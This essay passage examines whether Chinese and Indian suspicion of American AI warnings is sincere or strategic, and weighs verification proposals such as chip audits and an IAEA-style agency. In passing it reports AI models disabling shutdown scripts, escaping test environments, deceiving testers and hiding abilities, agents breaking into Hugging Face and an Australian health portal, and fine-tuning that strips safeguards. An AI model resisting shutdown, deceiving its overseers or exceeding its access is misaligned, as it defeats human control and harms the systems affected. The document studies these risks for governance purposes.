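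Government-approved shops sold Gou's book, so the censors evidently tolerated its argument, though the government never adopted it. Liu told The World (2016) that there were almost certainly climate sceptics among Chinese officials. *Building a World of Just Carbon Emissions*, a Chinese paper on Tsinghua University's website from after the Copenhagen conference, says that the essence of the matter is a contest between great powers for influence, not whether the world is warming. People who think this way distrust the motive and no longer ask about the risk.

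Scepticism of this sort has outlasted the Chinese government's change of policy. Chen and Ni (2026), in *Intersecting nexus of politics and science*, analysed 2,426 sceptical posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and describe such scepticism as a growing trend. The posts mix scientific doubts with national identity, rivalry between countries and claims about climate justice. For the people who write them, a complaint about unfair terms can become a reason to doubt the danger.

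### Why China changed course

Even in 2009, some people in China wanted the country to accept emissions limits. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua, argued that a Chinese commitment could help bring about a global agreement and was in China's own interest. China Dialogue (2009) reports that a member of the Chinese delegation, writing from climate talks in Bonn, called his proposal irresponsible and utopian. An NGO observer at the same talks replied that China would be in a weak position if it just repeated the word "equity".

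Negotiators could defend their country's official line without doubting climate change. Xie Zhenhua represented China at almost every climate conference from 2007. According to the Transition Institute 1.5 (2022), he defended Chinese positions energetically, but other negotiators found him firmly convinced of the need for rapid and massive action. They may have wanted to flatter a useful colleague, but his case makes it unsafe to infer that someone who takes a hard line on terms doubts the risk.

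In September 2020 Xi Jinping announced that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would become carbon neutral before 2060, removing as much carbon dioxide as it still emitted. Ding's team had thought a peak in 2026 impossible and one in the 2030s more realistic. China made the pledge without getting the allowance the team had claimed for it, or any payment for rich countries' past emissions.

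The old complaint may well have been sincere, because by 2020 cutting emissions had become much more attractive for China. People in its cities wanted cleaner air, and its companies led the world in solar panels and batteries. Xi's leadership also mattered. Experts interviewed for Carbon Brief's *Nine key moments that changed China's mind about climate change* trace his interest in the environment to 2003, long before he ran the country, and *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023) finds that the influence of Chinese climate scientists depended on active support from the leadership.

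China still calls itself a developing country in climate talks and still says that rich countries should lead and pay. The pledge shows that China could accept a remedy without its preferred terms once the remedy suited its economy.

### The ozone fund

India and China settled a smaller dispute of this type much sooner. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to cut their use of CFCs. It gave developing countries that used few CFCs a ten-year grace period, but India and China stayed out.

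Agarwal and Narain complained that rich countries were treating every Chinese family's dream of a refrigerator as a global curse, when India and China together made only 2 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals. In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, with 160 million dollars for its first three years and up to 80 million more if India and China joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

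The grace period had been on offer since 1987, so the holdouts probably joined because of the fund. They were also under pressure because the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and those restrictions applied to more of their trading partners as more countries joined.

Their decision to join shows that both countries would accept ozone rules on some terms, but not that they believed in the danger. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a government 100. The government values its own contribution to preventing the damage at 30 if it believes the damage is real, and at zero if it doesn't.

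| Payment from the fund | Government that believes | Government that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 80 | Joins | Refuses |
| 110 | Joins | Joins |

A poor country's response to an offer of money can show whether it doubts the problem or objects to the terms only if the offer covers just part of the cost. The ozone fund was meant to cover all of the agreed extra cost, so even a government that thought the ozone hole was a Western invention would have had little reason to refuse the money.

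Taking the money also doesn't show that the complaint was a bluff. A government that sincerely objected to paying for damage others had caused should be satisfied when they pay, but one that had exaggerated its grievance to get a bigger fund would behave the same way. A historian therefore needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Compensation was also cheap in the case of ozone, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes were on the way. Agarwal and Narain thought the ozone fund was paltry, but their own scheme for greenhouse gases would have cost fifteen rich and oil-producing countries about 110 billion dollars a year, more than a thousand times as much. In 2009 rich countries promised poor ones 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they reached that amount two years late. Such delays give poor countries a reason to distrust the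 next promise, whatever they think about climate change.

### How AI differs

Agarwal and Narain used WRI's own figures to attack WRI, and Ding used emission records from an American government laboratory. The two sides could disagree bitterly about fairness because they agreed on what a tonne of emissions was. AI has no comparable unit, and computing power is a poor substitute, as Gupta and Reddie argue. A government that wants the risk divided differently therefore has no agreed quantity to divide.

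Secret AI training runs are also harder to detect than banned CFC emissions, because they release no distinctive gas that neighbouring countries can measure. After 2012, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected a rise in a banned CFC and helped trace much of it to eastern China.

Countries that lead in AI also have no historical debt of the same kind. Much of the carbon dioxide that American factories emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, which leaves other countries less room to emit. Training an early language model did not limit later developers in this way. Countries that are behind could still claim that the leaders started a dangerous race or trained their models on the whole world's writing, but these claims do not yield a sum like Ding's.

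The largest difference between climate change and AI is in what the remedy takes away. Carbon dioxide is only a by-product of the electricity and transport people want, so China could promise to give up emissions and keep its growth. A limit on frontier AI may restrict the capability that a country wants. Paying countries that are behind to accept a limit would mean putting a price on power and security as well as on lost income. The closest equivalent to a solar panel would be a way to build equally capable AI that stays under human control. If the leaders shared it, the countries behind them would have much less to object to.

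## When is the suspicion of AI warnings a posture and when is it believed?

On Monday 14 September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about Amodei's essay by complaining of fearmongering. On Tuesday, when reporters asked him about the American warnings again, he called for stronger safeguards on AI "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

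A government can fear AI and still think that a rival warns about it for gain. It can also voice this suspicion as a strategic posture, without believing it, to win a concession or impress other countries. Speeches alone rarely show whether the suspicion is sincere, so most of the tests below are based on conduct.

### Five tests

| Test | Points to posture | Points to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Do private and public statements agree? | In private, officials treat the rival's warning as honest | They voice the same suspicion when no foreigner is listening |
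| Does the state issue the same warning itself? | Only to foreigners, or never | Regularly, to its own officials and companies |
| Does it accept costly rules at home? | Its rules against the danger cost its developers almost nothing | It holds its own developers back |
| Does its view change when its position changes? | The complaint vanishes once the state is ahead | The complaint survives |
| How does it respond to equal terms or compensation? | It refuses terms that answer its complaint | It accepts them, even at some cost |

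The table fits China's position, which is that AI is dangerous but that the Americans who warn about it want an advantage and offer unfair terms. That position is more believable if Chinese officials worry about the danger themselves. For a government that called the danger an invention, the results of the second and third tests would have the opposite meaning. If its ministers gave the same warning at home, or held back its own companies, they could hardly think that foreigners had made the danger up.

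Any of the tests can mislead. A government might refuse fair terms because it doubts that the other side will keep them. It might also accept generous terms without believing in the danger, as the ozone fund showed.

### What Chinese officials tell each other

Historians can judge Stalin's motives partly because they have his files, but nobody outside the Chinese government has similar records of its AI policy. *Special Edition*, by Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, reports that Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety in private meetings with Chinese officials around the time of a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. So China's leaders have had access to people who worry about AI, but this doesn't reveal what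 the leaders thought.

The next best evidence is what officials write mainly for Chinese readers. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, has published a framework on AI safety every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded that the second version of the framework was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Its official English translation and its reference to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative could suggest diplomacy, but TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of taking it to the UN the following week, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards.

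The third version of the framework follows the same pattern. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a state news agency notice, reports that it was released at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, on the day of Guo's first answer. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists 26 institutions, universities and companies among its contributors. They can't have drafted it in the two days after Amodei's essay, so it wasn't a reply to him, although Guo used it diplomatically within a day.

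TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of AI's dangers and also accuses certain countries of using technological monopoly and export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" cut the global supply chain. It lists this conduct as an AI safety risk, just after back doors in chips and flaws in software components.

Repeating the charge to Chinese engineers is some evidence of belief, since it wins nothing from Washington. The evidence isn't strong, because foreigners can read the English version and a state committee would probably include the official line whatever its members thought. Most of the entry is also true for a Chinese developer, who may lose access to chips, and only the word "maliciously" is about motive.

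Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, made a more personal statement on 13 September, when he posted an essay on how people might live alongside superhuman AI. He described one future in which everyone is better off and another in which a few companies hold most of the resources and keep the best AI for themselves. He wanted the most advanced AI to be made open and cheap, and wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that" (Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

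Liu's employer competes with both companies, so he isn't neutral. But he wrote that AI would probably match his own work within a year, that developers were fixated on destroying themselves, and that he kept going only because stopping would change nothing. A press office probably wouldn't write that. He seems to believe both that AI is dangerous and that American companies shouldn't control it.

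### The same warning in Chinese

China does well on the second test. TC260 writes in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will outrun human foresight and control. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. It also proposes research into shared norms for catastrophic risks.

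The list of risks includes models that take permissions nobody gave them, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of some models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The Chinese committee names one of the two dangers behind Amodei's appeal, recursive self-improvement, and describes incidents very like the other, the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese regulators had also raised these dangers before he did. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, said on 1 September that models escaping their test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety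 in China* lists a brief on the regulator's warnings about loss of control, which Concordia's Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad published on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay.

Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Beijing and Amodei have more in common on the dangers than their exchange in September suggested, but they are much further apart on the remedy. TC260 describes innovation as the first priority, and its principles include no call to slow down.

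China's leaders have also warned about losing control of AI. Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology". He said there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, The Standard reports. In Shanghai that July, Xi said that countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control. Both men were speaking partly to foreigners, so their words are weaker evidence of belief than Wang's. But they spoke before September, so the foreign ministry didn't invent the concern that month to answer Amodei.

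In an essay of 13 September on AI in hostile hands, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described six main risks (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to the computer systems that run China's infrastructure. A security ministry has an obvious interest in describing foreign threats, but the essay is still better evidence that Chinese officials fear American AI than that they fear AI nobody controls.

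#### How soon?

Chinese officials may accept that humans could lose control of AI and still think the danger remote. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that because Chinese AI companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, they expect self-improving AI to escape human control much later than Americans do. He thinks policymakers seem to share that view, and he sees only limited signs that they are starting to take large-scale threats more seriously.

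A ranking by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, supports him. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control "medium-low priority" because it was unlikely soon, though it would be very severe. It ranked data leaks by chatbots higher.

This difference over timing could produce sincere suspicion. Suppose a Chinese official thinks that runaway AI is at least ten years off. A rival then publishes an essay saying that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year and asking for tighter chip controls. The official will wonder why the rival is saying this now, and commercial or national advantage is the obvious answer. The official can believe the danger is real and still think it is too far away to explain the request.

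The official view of timing may be changing, since TC260's September framework describes the self-acceleration as already visible. In February 2026 CAICT also added tests for self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports.

### What China makes its own companies do

Chinese AI companies face burdensome rules. Chan writes that most new public models must pass a series of tests before release, and that companies must label AI-generated content. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes further limits on companion chatbots. But most of these rules protect children, social stability and the government's control over what people read. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

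Rules on loss of control are newer and much weaker. The framework isn't law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick regulators can measure companies against, in an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The AI clause added to China's cybersecurity law created no new legal requirements, and separate guidelines for AI emergencies only briefly mentioned the most severe risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

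A firmer policy, from May 2026, lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse said would be the first in the world. Unlike Amodei, they haven't proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

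The weak rules may become stronger. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of its first framework. Ten days after its second framework, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does.

For now, though, these measures don't require Chinese companies to train their next models more slowly. On the third test, China looks only mildly worried about loss of control, as expected of a government that thinks the danger is years away. The Trump administration, which rejected a slowdown outright, would do no better on this test.

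Limits on open-weight models would be a much harder test. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, describes these models as a geopolitical position for China. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on a Chinese one. TC260 admits that open models are hard to make safe after release. If Beijing held back a strong model for that reason, it would give up some influence abroad.

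Schaefer thinks a major security incident could bring this about. Based on China's conduct over COVID-19, she also thinks Beijing would then close itself off and not share what had happened. Foreigners might therefore never see the best evidence that China believed the warning.

### When China is ahead, and when someone makes an offer

China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that its complaints can fade when its position improves. Nobody can yet apply the fourth test to AI, because China is still behind the United States.

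The framework condemns export controls as a coercive measure, but China has used them where it holds the advantage. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, told AFP that China had strangled American access to rare-earth minerals in response to Trump's tariffs. Beijing can say it was retaliating, which is different from trying to keep a rival behind. Still, it seems to object less to export controls in general than to those aimed at China.

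The fifth test requires an offer, and the United States hasn't made one that would answer the Chinese complaint. It agreed in December 2025 to sell China the H200 chip, but it kept the best chips off limits and didn't make the sale part of a bargain over safety. Nine months later TC260 was still complaining about export controls. China has also added the complaint that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice. This looks less like an excuse because Americans had only recently begun to ask for such a ban.

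The five tests therefore give mixed results for China. The second is good evidence that officials take the danger seriously, and the third suggests that they don't think it urgent. The other three offer only weak evidence that their distrust of Americans is sincere.

### Is the real worry political control?

Some readers of the Chinese documents think safety is a secondary concern in them. A commentary in OhmyNews points out that the framework covers respect for sovereignty, "cognitive warfare" and threats to national ideology. Its criteria for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides, a diplomatic demand unrelated to how a model behaves. The commentary concludes that China fears technology that escapes the order of state and society, whereas Americans fear technology that escapes human control.

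Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Chinese Communist Party worries about AI escaping human control because it would then have escaped the party's control as well. This political motive makes the fear easier to believe, since a party that wants to supervise everything has an extra reason to fear a machine nobody controls, though it also helps explain why the strictest rules are about the opinions in chatbots' answers.

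A bureaucratic motive is possible too. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the cyberspace regulator has become reluctant to issue binding laws on AI and maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. It adds that many academic debates about AI governance seem to have little effect on policy. If so, a new paragraph on recursive self-improvement could reflect the interests of the experts who drafted it more than the priorities of anyone with power over budgets or companies.

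### The safety association

Some Chinese experts are themselves worried about AI. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its leaders include Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both are serious scientists who share Hinton's and Bengio's concerns.

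The association is weaker evidence of what the state believes. Its name gives development and safety equal weight. It is meant to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, and its founders introduced it at a summit abroad. It has no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing anything. TC260 writes the framework, CAICT runs the benchmark and government departments make the rules.

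### Where the evidence runs out for India

India's government has hardly accused anyone, so there is much less suspicion to test. On the second test, Modi gave a mild version of the warning in Delhi, in front of foreign guests, when he spoke about keeping control of AI. On the third, the IT ministry is tightening its rules on reporting incidents, but India gives up little by doing so because it has no frontier developers to hold back.

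The only evidence for the fourth test comes from nuclear policy. India complained about an unequal nuclear order for forty years, then accepted an exemption from that order's export rules. It might likewise complain less about exclusive AI clubs if one invited it to join, but that is a guess from a single case. The fifth test has barely begun. Washington promised India continued access to American models without asking it to accept any limits in return, so India's reaction doesn't show what limits it would accept.

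The first test matters most for India, but it is also hardest to run there because India's reliance on American companies discourages open accusations. Indian officials could distrust all of Amodei's essay and still be polite about it. Their silence about that distrust would then be the posture, and a test that starts from public complaints can't detect it. There is even less evidence for poorer countries, often only a signature on a declaration.

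### Believing what it is useful to say

Suspicion of AI warnings is often both a posture and a belief, because people can think a rival is lying and also know that saying so helps their own side. In September, the Tsinghua researcher Xiao Qian pointed out that Chinese models compete with Anthropic's. In April 2025, she had argued that China and the United States should build trust to "address the existential risks of AI". She was probably sincere both times.

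Schaefer similarly thinks China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Many governments would find it both convenient and easy to believe that their own progress isn't the problem.

A posture can also turn into a belief. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer after hearing it several times. Institutions can add to this effect. Someone who joined the Chinese foreign ministry in 2023 has heard throughout their career that developed countries build exclusive clubs, and will probably do better there by repeating this than by doubting it. An engineer who reads TC260's framework finds malicious export controls in the same list as hallucinations and poisoned data. People who learn such claims this way may believe them, even if whoever first wrote them may have meant them as bargaining points.

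American conduct helps as well, since Sullivan and others have been open about wanting a large lead.

A government may keep repeating a complaint out of habit after its leaders have stopped caring about it. Two officials in the same ministry can also make the same complaint when only one of them believes it, so the question of what "China" believes may have no single answer.

It can be more useful to ask what would change if the suspicion disappeared. If Chinese leaders became certain that Amodei was sincere, they would probably take his evidence more seriously and perhaps give loss of control higher priority, but they would still object to the chip controls.

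### Censors, translators and hopeful readers

All of this evidence has passed through several filters. Liu stopped describing the happier future partway through, remarking that the rest might not get past the censors. A Chinese writer who thought Amodei was honest and the foreign ministry was wrong would have more trouble being heard than Liu did. When the published replies all express distrust of Amodei, readers can't tell how many people disagree but keep quiet.

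Translation makes the Chinese texts look more like American ones than they are. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an "AI safety" document may largely concern hackers and politics. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage from the second framework about loss of control over knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, which refers to terrorists acquiring that knowledge. In the third framework, the same Chinese word also covers a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse. Li's phrase in Dalian was about technology in general. Counting these terms would exaggerate how much Chinese officials worry about rogue AI.

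Western readers also look for what they hope to find. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng appears in four of its twelve entries. The paper dates the founding of the safety association to June 2025, four months after the launch in Paris. Concordia also favours cooperation, but it is a more useful source because it reports disappointing findings, such as the cybersecurity clause that required nothing new.

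People who want to show that China is careless choose their evidence too. When Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in a paper, for instance, it emphasised how few Chinese developers publish safety tests.

The choice of what to quote can matter a lot. For example, MIRI quotes Zhang Jun's 2023 speech to the UN Security Council on being able to stop AI but leaves out his complaint about technological hegemony.

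## What would make a leader's warning easier to believe?

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

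Better evidence might have persuaded the delegates that the fear was reasonable, but it would not have helped China get chips or shown a distrustful official that America would accept a limit on itself.

### Evidence the follower can check for itself

A government that thinks the danger is small needs evidence from someone other than the leading country. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is the best-known attempt to provide that evidence. Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and more than 100 experts write it by reviewing research that others have published.

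Xiao Qian was unimpressed by Amodei, but in June 2026 she cited the report as a reason for the two countries to cooperate. Her article opens a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). She took two dangers from the report, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control only as something that experts from both countries discuss. That may be because hackers already exist, while a permanent loss of control is still a forecast, which a review of published research cannot confirm.

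The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members and no more than two of any nationality. A government that saw the Bletchley summit as a rich countries' meeting can't easily say the same of this panel. The panel is likely to be slow for a field that changes within months, because a large group with a broad remit takes time to agree. It also depends on what companies choose to publish.

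Joint testing would be more convincing, because each side would see the results for itself. The two governments could agree on a set of tasks, run them on their own models and compare scores. If a Chinese institute gave a long task to a Chinese model and the model broke out of its test environment, officials in Beijing would not have to take an American's word that such things happen. Two Western governments carried out the assessment of Kimi K3, so a sceptic in Beijing can discount its findings much as he discounts Amodei's warnings.

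Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This would be a modest start, because governments can compare methods without showing each other any results. Detailed results would persuade more people, but a full record of how a model broke into a network would also teach others how to do it. Officials may also take good results from today's models as proof that stronger ones will be safe, much as Abhishek Singh took comfort from two years in which the worst had not happened.

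### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have started on some of this. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, CCTV News reported. Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the countries had agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

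The main use of an incident channel is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a coordinated operation, and that there may be little time to find out which it is. The channel could also change minds about the risk. A government's reports of its own companies' failures are embarrassing to admit, so they are more believable than an essay about what might happen next year.

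First, the United States and China have to agree on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests they might report any case where an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

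The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health data portal. Washington might not have to tell Beijing about that break-in under either test, because the portal was not in the United States or China and no hospital closed.

Triolo adds that each government would need technical staff to handle the messages and a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, treats loss of control as a practical problem and gives a similar list for the November talks. It says the countries should agree on which behaviour counts as a severe loss of control, how quickly they must report it and what happens if they don't.

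Agreeing on shared terms is slow. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. The reports are still useful because one Chinese word covers both safety and security.

By December the two governments had held at least one round of the dialogue, but the channel seems to have been no more than a plan. In mid-November commentators were still asking how the governments would define an incident and who would answer at each end. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, and on the 24th an opinion article in Caixin, a Chinese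 business publication, still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether that round took place.

### Limits that bind the leader

A government that distrusts the leader's motive will look for a limit that the leader accepts before others do, or at least at the same time. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were such limits, but they were short, and a company can end its own pause at any time.

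A long pause by one country is hard to sustain, because that country loses its lead if the follower carries on. Even a follower that isn't hostile may carry on if it doubts the danger or doubts that the pause will last. Politicians in the leading country will point to the shrinking gap every month. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

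The leader could instead stop for one month, and renew the pause only if the follower has accepted the same limit and inspectors have confirmed it. The leader would then risk one month of its lead at a time. But a smaller sacrifice is less convincing, and if inspectors need three months to finish, the leader risks three months of its lead.

A leader's promise to accept the same limits as other countries adds no credibility to its warning unless they can inspect whether it complies. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

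Computing power may be easier to check on than generals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

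Suppose a company secretly diverts a share *s* of its chips, and every diverted chip fails the test. If the auditor tests *n* chips, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 5 per cent of chips were diverted, 20 puzzles would expose the cheating 64 per cent of the time, and 60 puzzles would expose it 95 per cent of the time. The puzzles don't help against a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Such a centre could run on smuggled chips, and American prosecutors say a single network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

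China would also have to trust the inspection equipment. TC260 lists back doors in chips as an AI safety risk, so Beijing might see a monitor built into an American chip as a back door. Both sides would need to examine the design, and each would then know more about how to defeat it.

### An "NPT for AI"

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, had certified its rules for frontier AI.

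| | What it gives up | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Country with frontier companies | Unsupervised training: companies report large runs in advance, assess their risks, protect the models from theft and share safety tests | Chips, and some assurance that others are not training in secret |
| Country that supplies advanced chips | Sales to uncertified countries | The same assurance |
| Country with no frontier companies | Advanced chip imports until the agency certifies its rules | Chips, and a share of the benefits that the agency promotes |

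National regulators would do most of the supervising at first. The agency would run its own tests of frontier models, monitor whether countries met its standards, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Requirements would begin at a threshold of training computation, which was 10²⁶ operations when Belfield wrote. The threshold would rise over time so that only a few companies were ever above it.

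Belfield thinks the chip trade is concentrated enough for his plan to work. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also says the plan would be much less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power.

The plan is fairer than the NPT in one way. A country qualifies by what it does, so there is no equivalent of the 1967 cutoff that shut India out. But the only penalty is the loss of imported chips, so countries with the least control over the supply, such as Brazil, would have much more to fear from the agency than the United States and its allies would.

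Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in one large joint project. The plan has five phases, and agreements with adversaries come last. An American who wanted to reassure China would have to reverse that order, or at least bring China in while the countries were still writing the rules. Otherwise, China Daily's complaint about a club with rules drafted before the guest list would apply to the plan.

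China might also want the chips less than the plan assumes. Bessent said that it had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence, while it tries to build its own. It might still want the newest ones, but those are not on offer. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept selling it none. His Commerce Department had also added restrictions on using advanced chips through data centres abroad, which Chinese companies had relied on. The terms on chips were getting worse for China while the two leaders talked about safety, and the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction over American chip restrictions in the background of the meeting.

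### How to share the benefits

Countries far behind in AI care more about using it than about training the largest models. Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the Tsinghua collection, suggests that China and the United States start joint pilot projects under the UN in fields such as disease forecasting, farming, disaster management and basic education. A health ministry could use an early warning system without getting a model it could turn into a weapon, but it would depend on whoever ran the system.

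In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers a more generous option, in which a country that restricts access to models or chips also provides "governed alternatives", such as subsidised cloud computing that auditors can monitor. A university in Nairobi could then afford to adapt a model to Swahili, and the provider would keep records in case someone used the same machines to plan a cyberattack.

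What countries share determines how far they can take it back.

| What is shared | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finished services | Yes | Dependence on the supplier |
| Monitored cloud computing | Yes | Dependence, and foreigners can see how it is used |
| Advanced chips | Only future deliveries | The buyer can use them for weapons or resell them |
| Open-weight models | No | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

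India's complaint about abrupt cut-offs concerns the first two rows. But these things are safer to share because suppliers can withdraw them. A treaty could reduce the conflict by stating when a supplier may cut off access and requiring notice, with an exception for emergencies. Indian officials would probably scrutinize that exception closely after the Fable 5 episode.

### Does restricting open-weight models make anyone safer?

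The usual objection to sharing AI capability is that it spreads the danger, most clearly with open-weight models. Gomes accepts this but argues that restriction may make matters worse.

Most countries have no realistic way to train a large model. One study Gomes cites found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. If governments also cut off open-weight models, Gomes expects people to use unauthorised tools, rent more from foreign cloud companies and turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Auditors would then see less of what people were doing. He also points out that safeguards can be removed from closed models as well as open ones. Researchers removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

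The argument about closed models is weaker than it looks. OpenAI can monitor its customisation service, close accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this with a model that users have downloaded. The smuggling that Gomes cites shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions make the world less safe. A rule that stops half of all dangerous use may still be worth having, even if it hides the rest.

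His argument about who would be harmed is stronger. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so if the United States banned American companies from releasing them, the main effect would be to push users in Africa and Latin America towards Chinese models. If China joined the ban, many of those users would lose the models they use now.

Gomes would keep model weights widely available and have chips verify how people run and modify the models. Large models need data centres, so these checks could cover the most capable ones. They would do little about smaller models that run on an ordinary computer, or about the millions of chips already in use without the necessary features.

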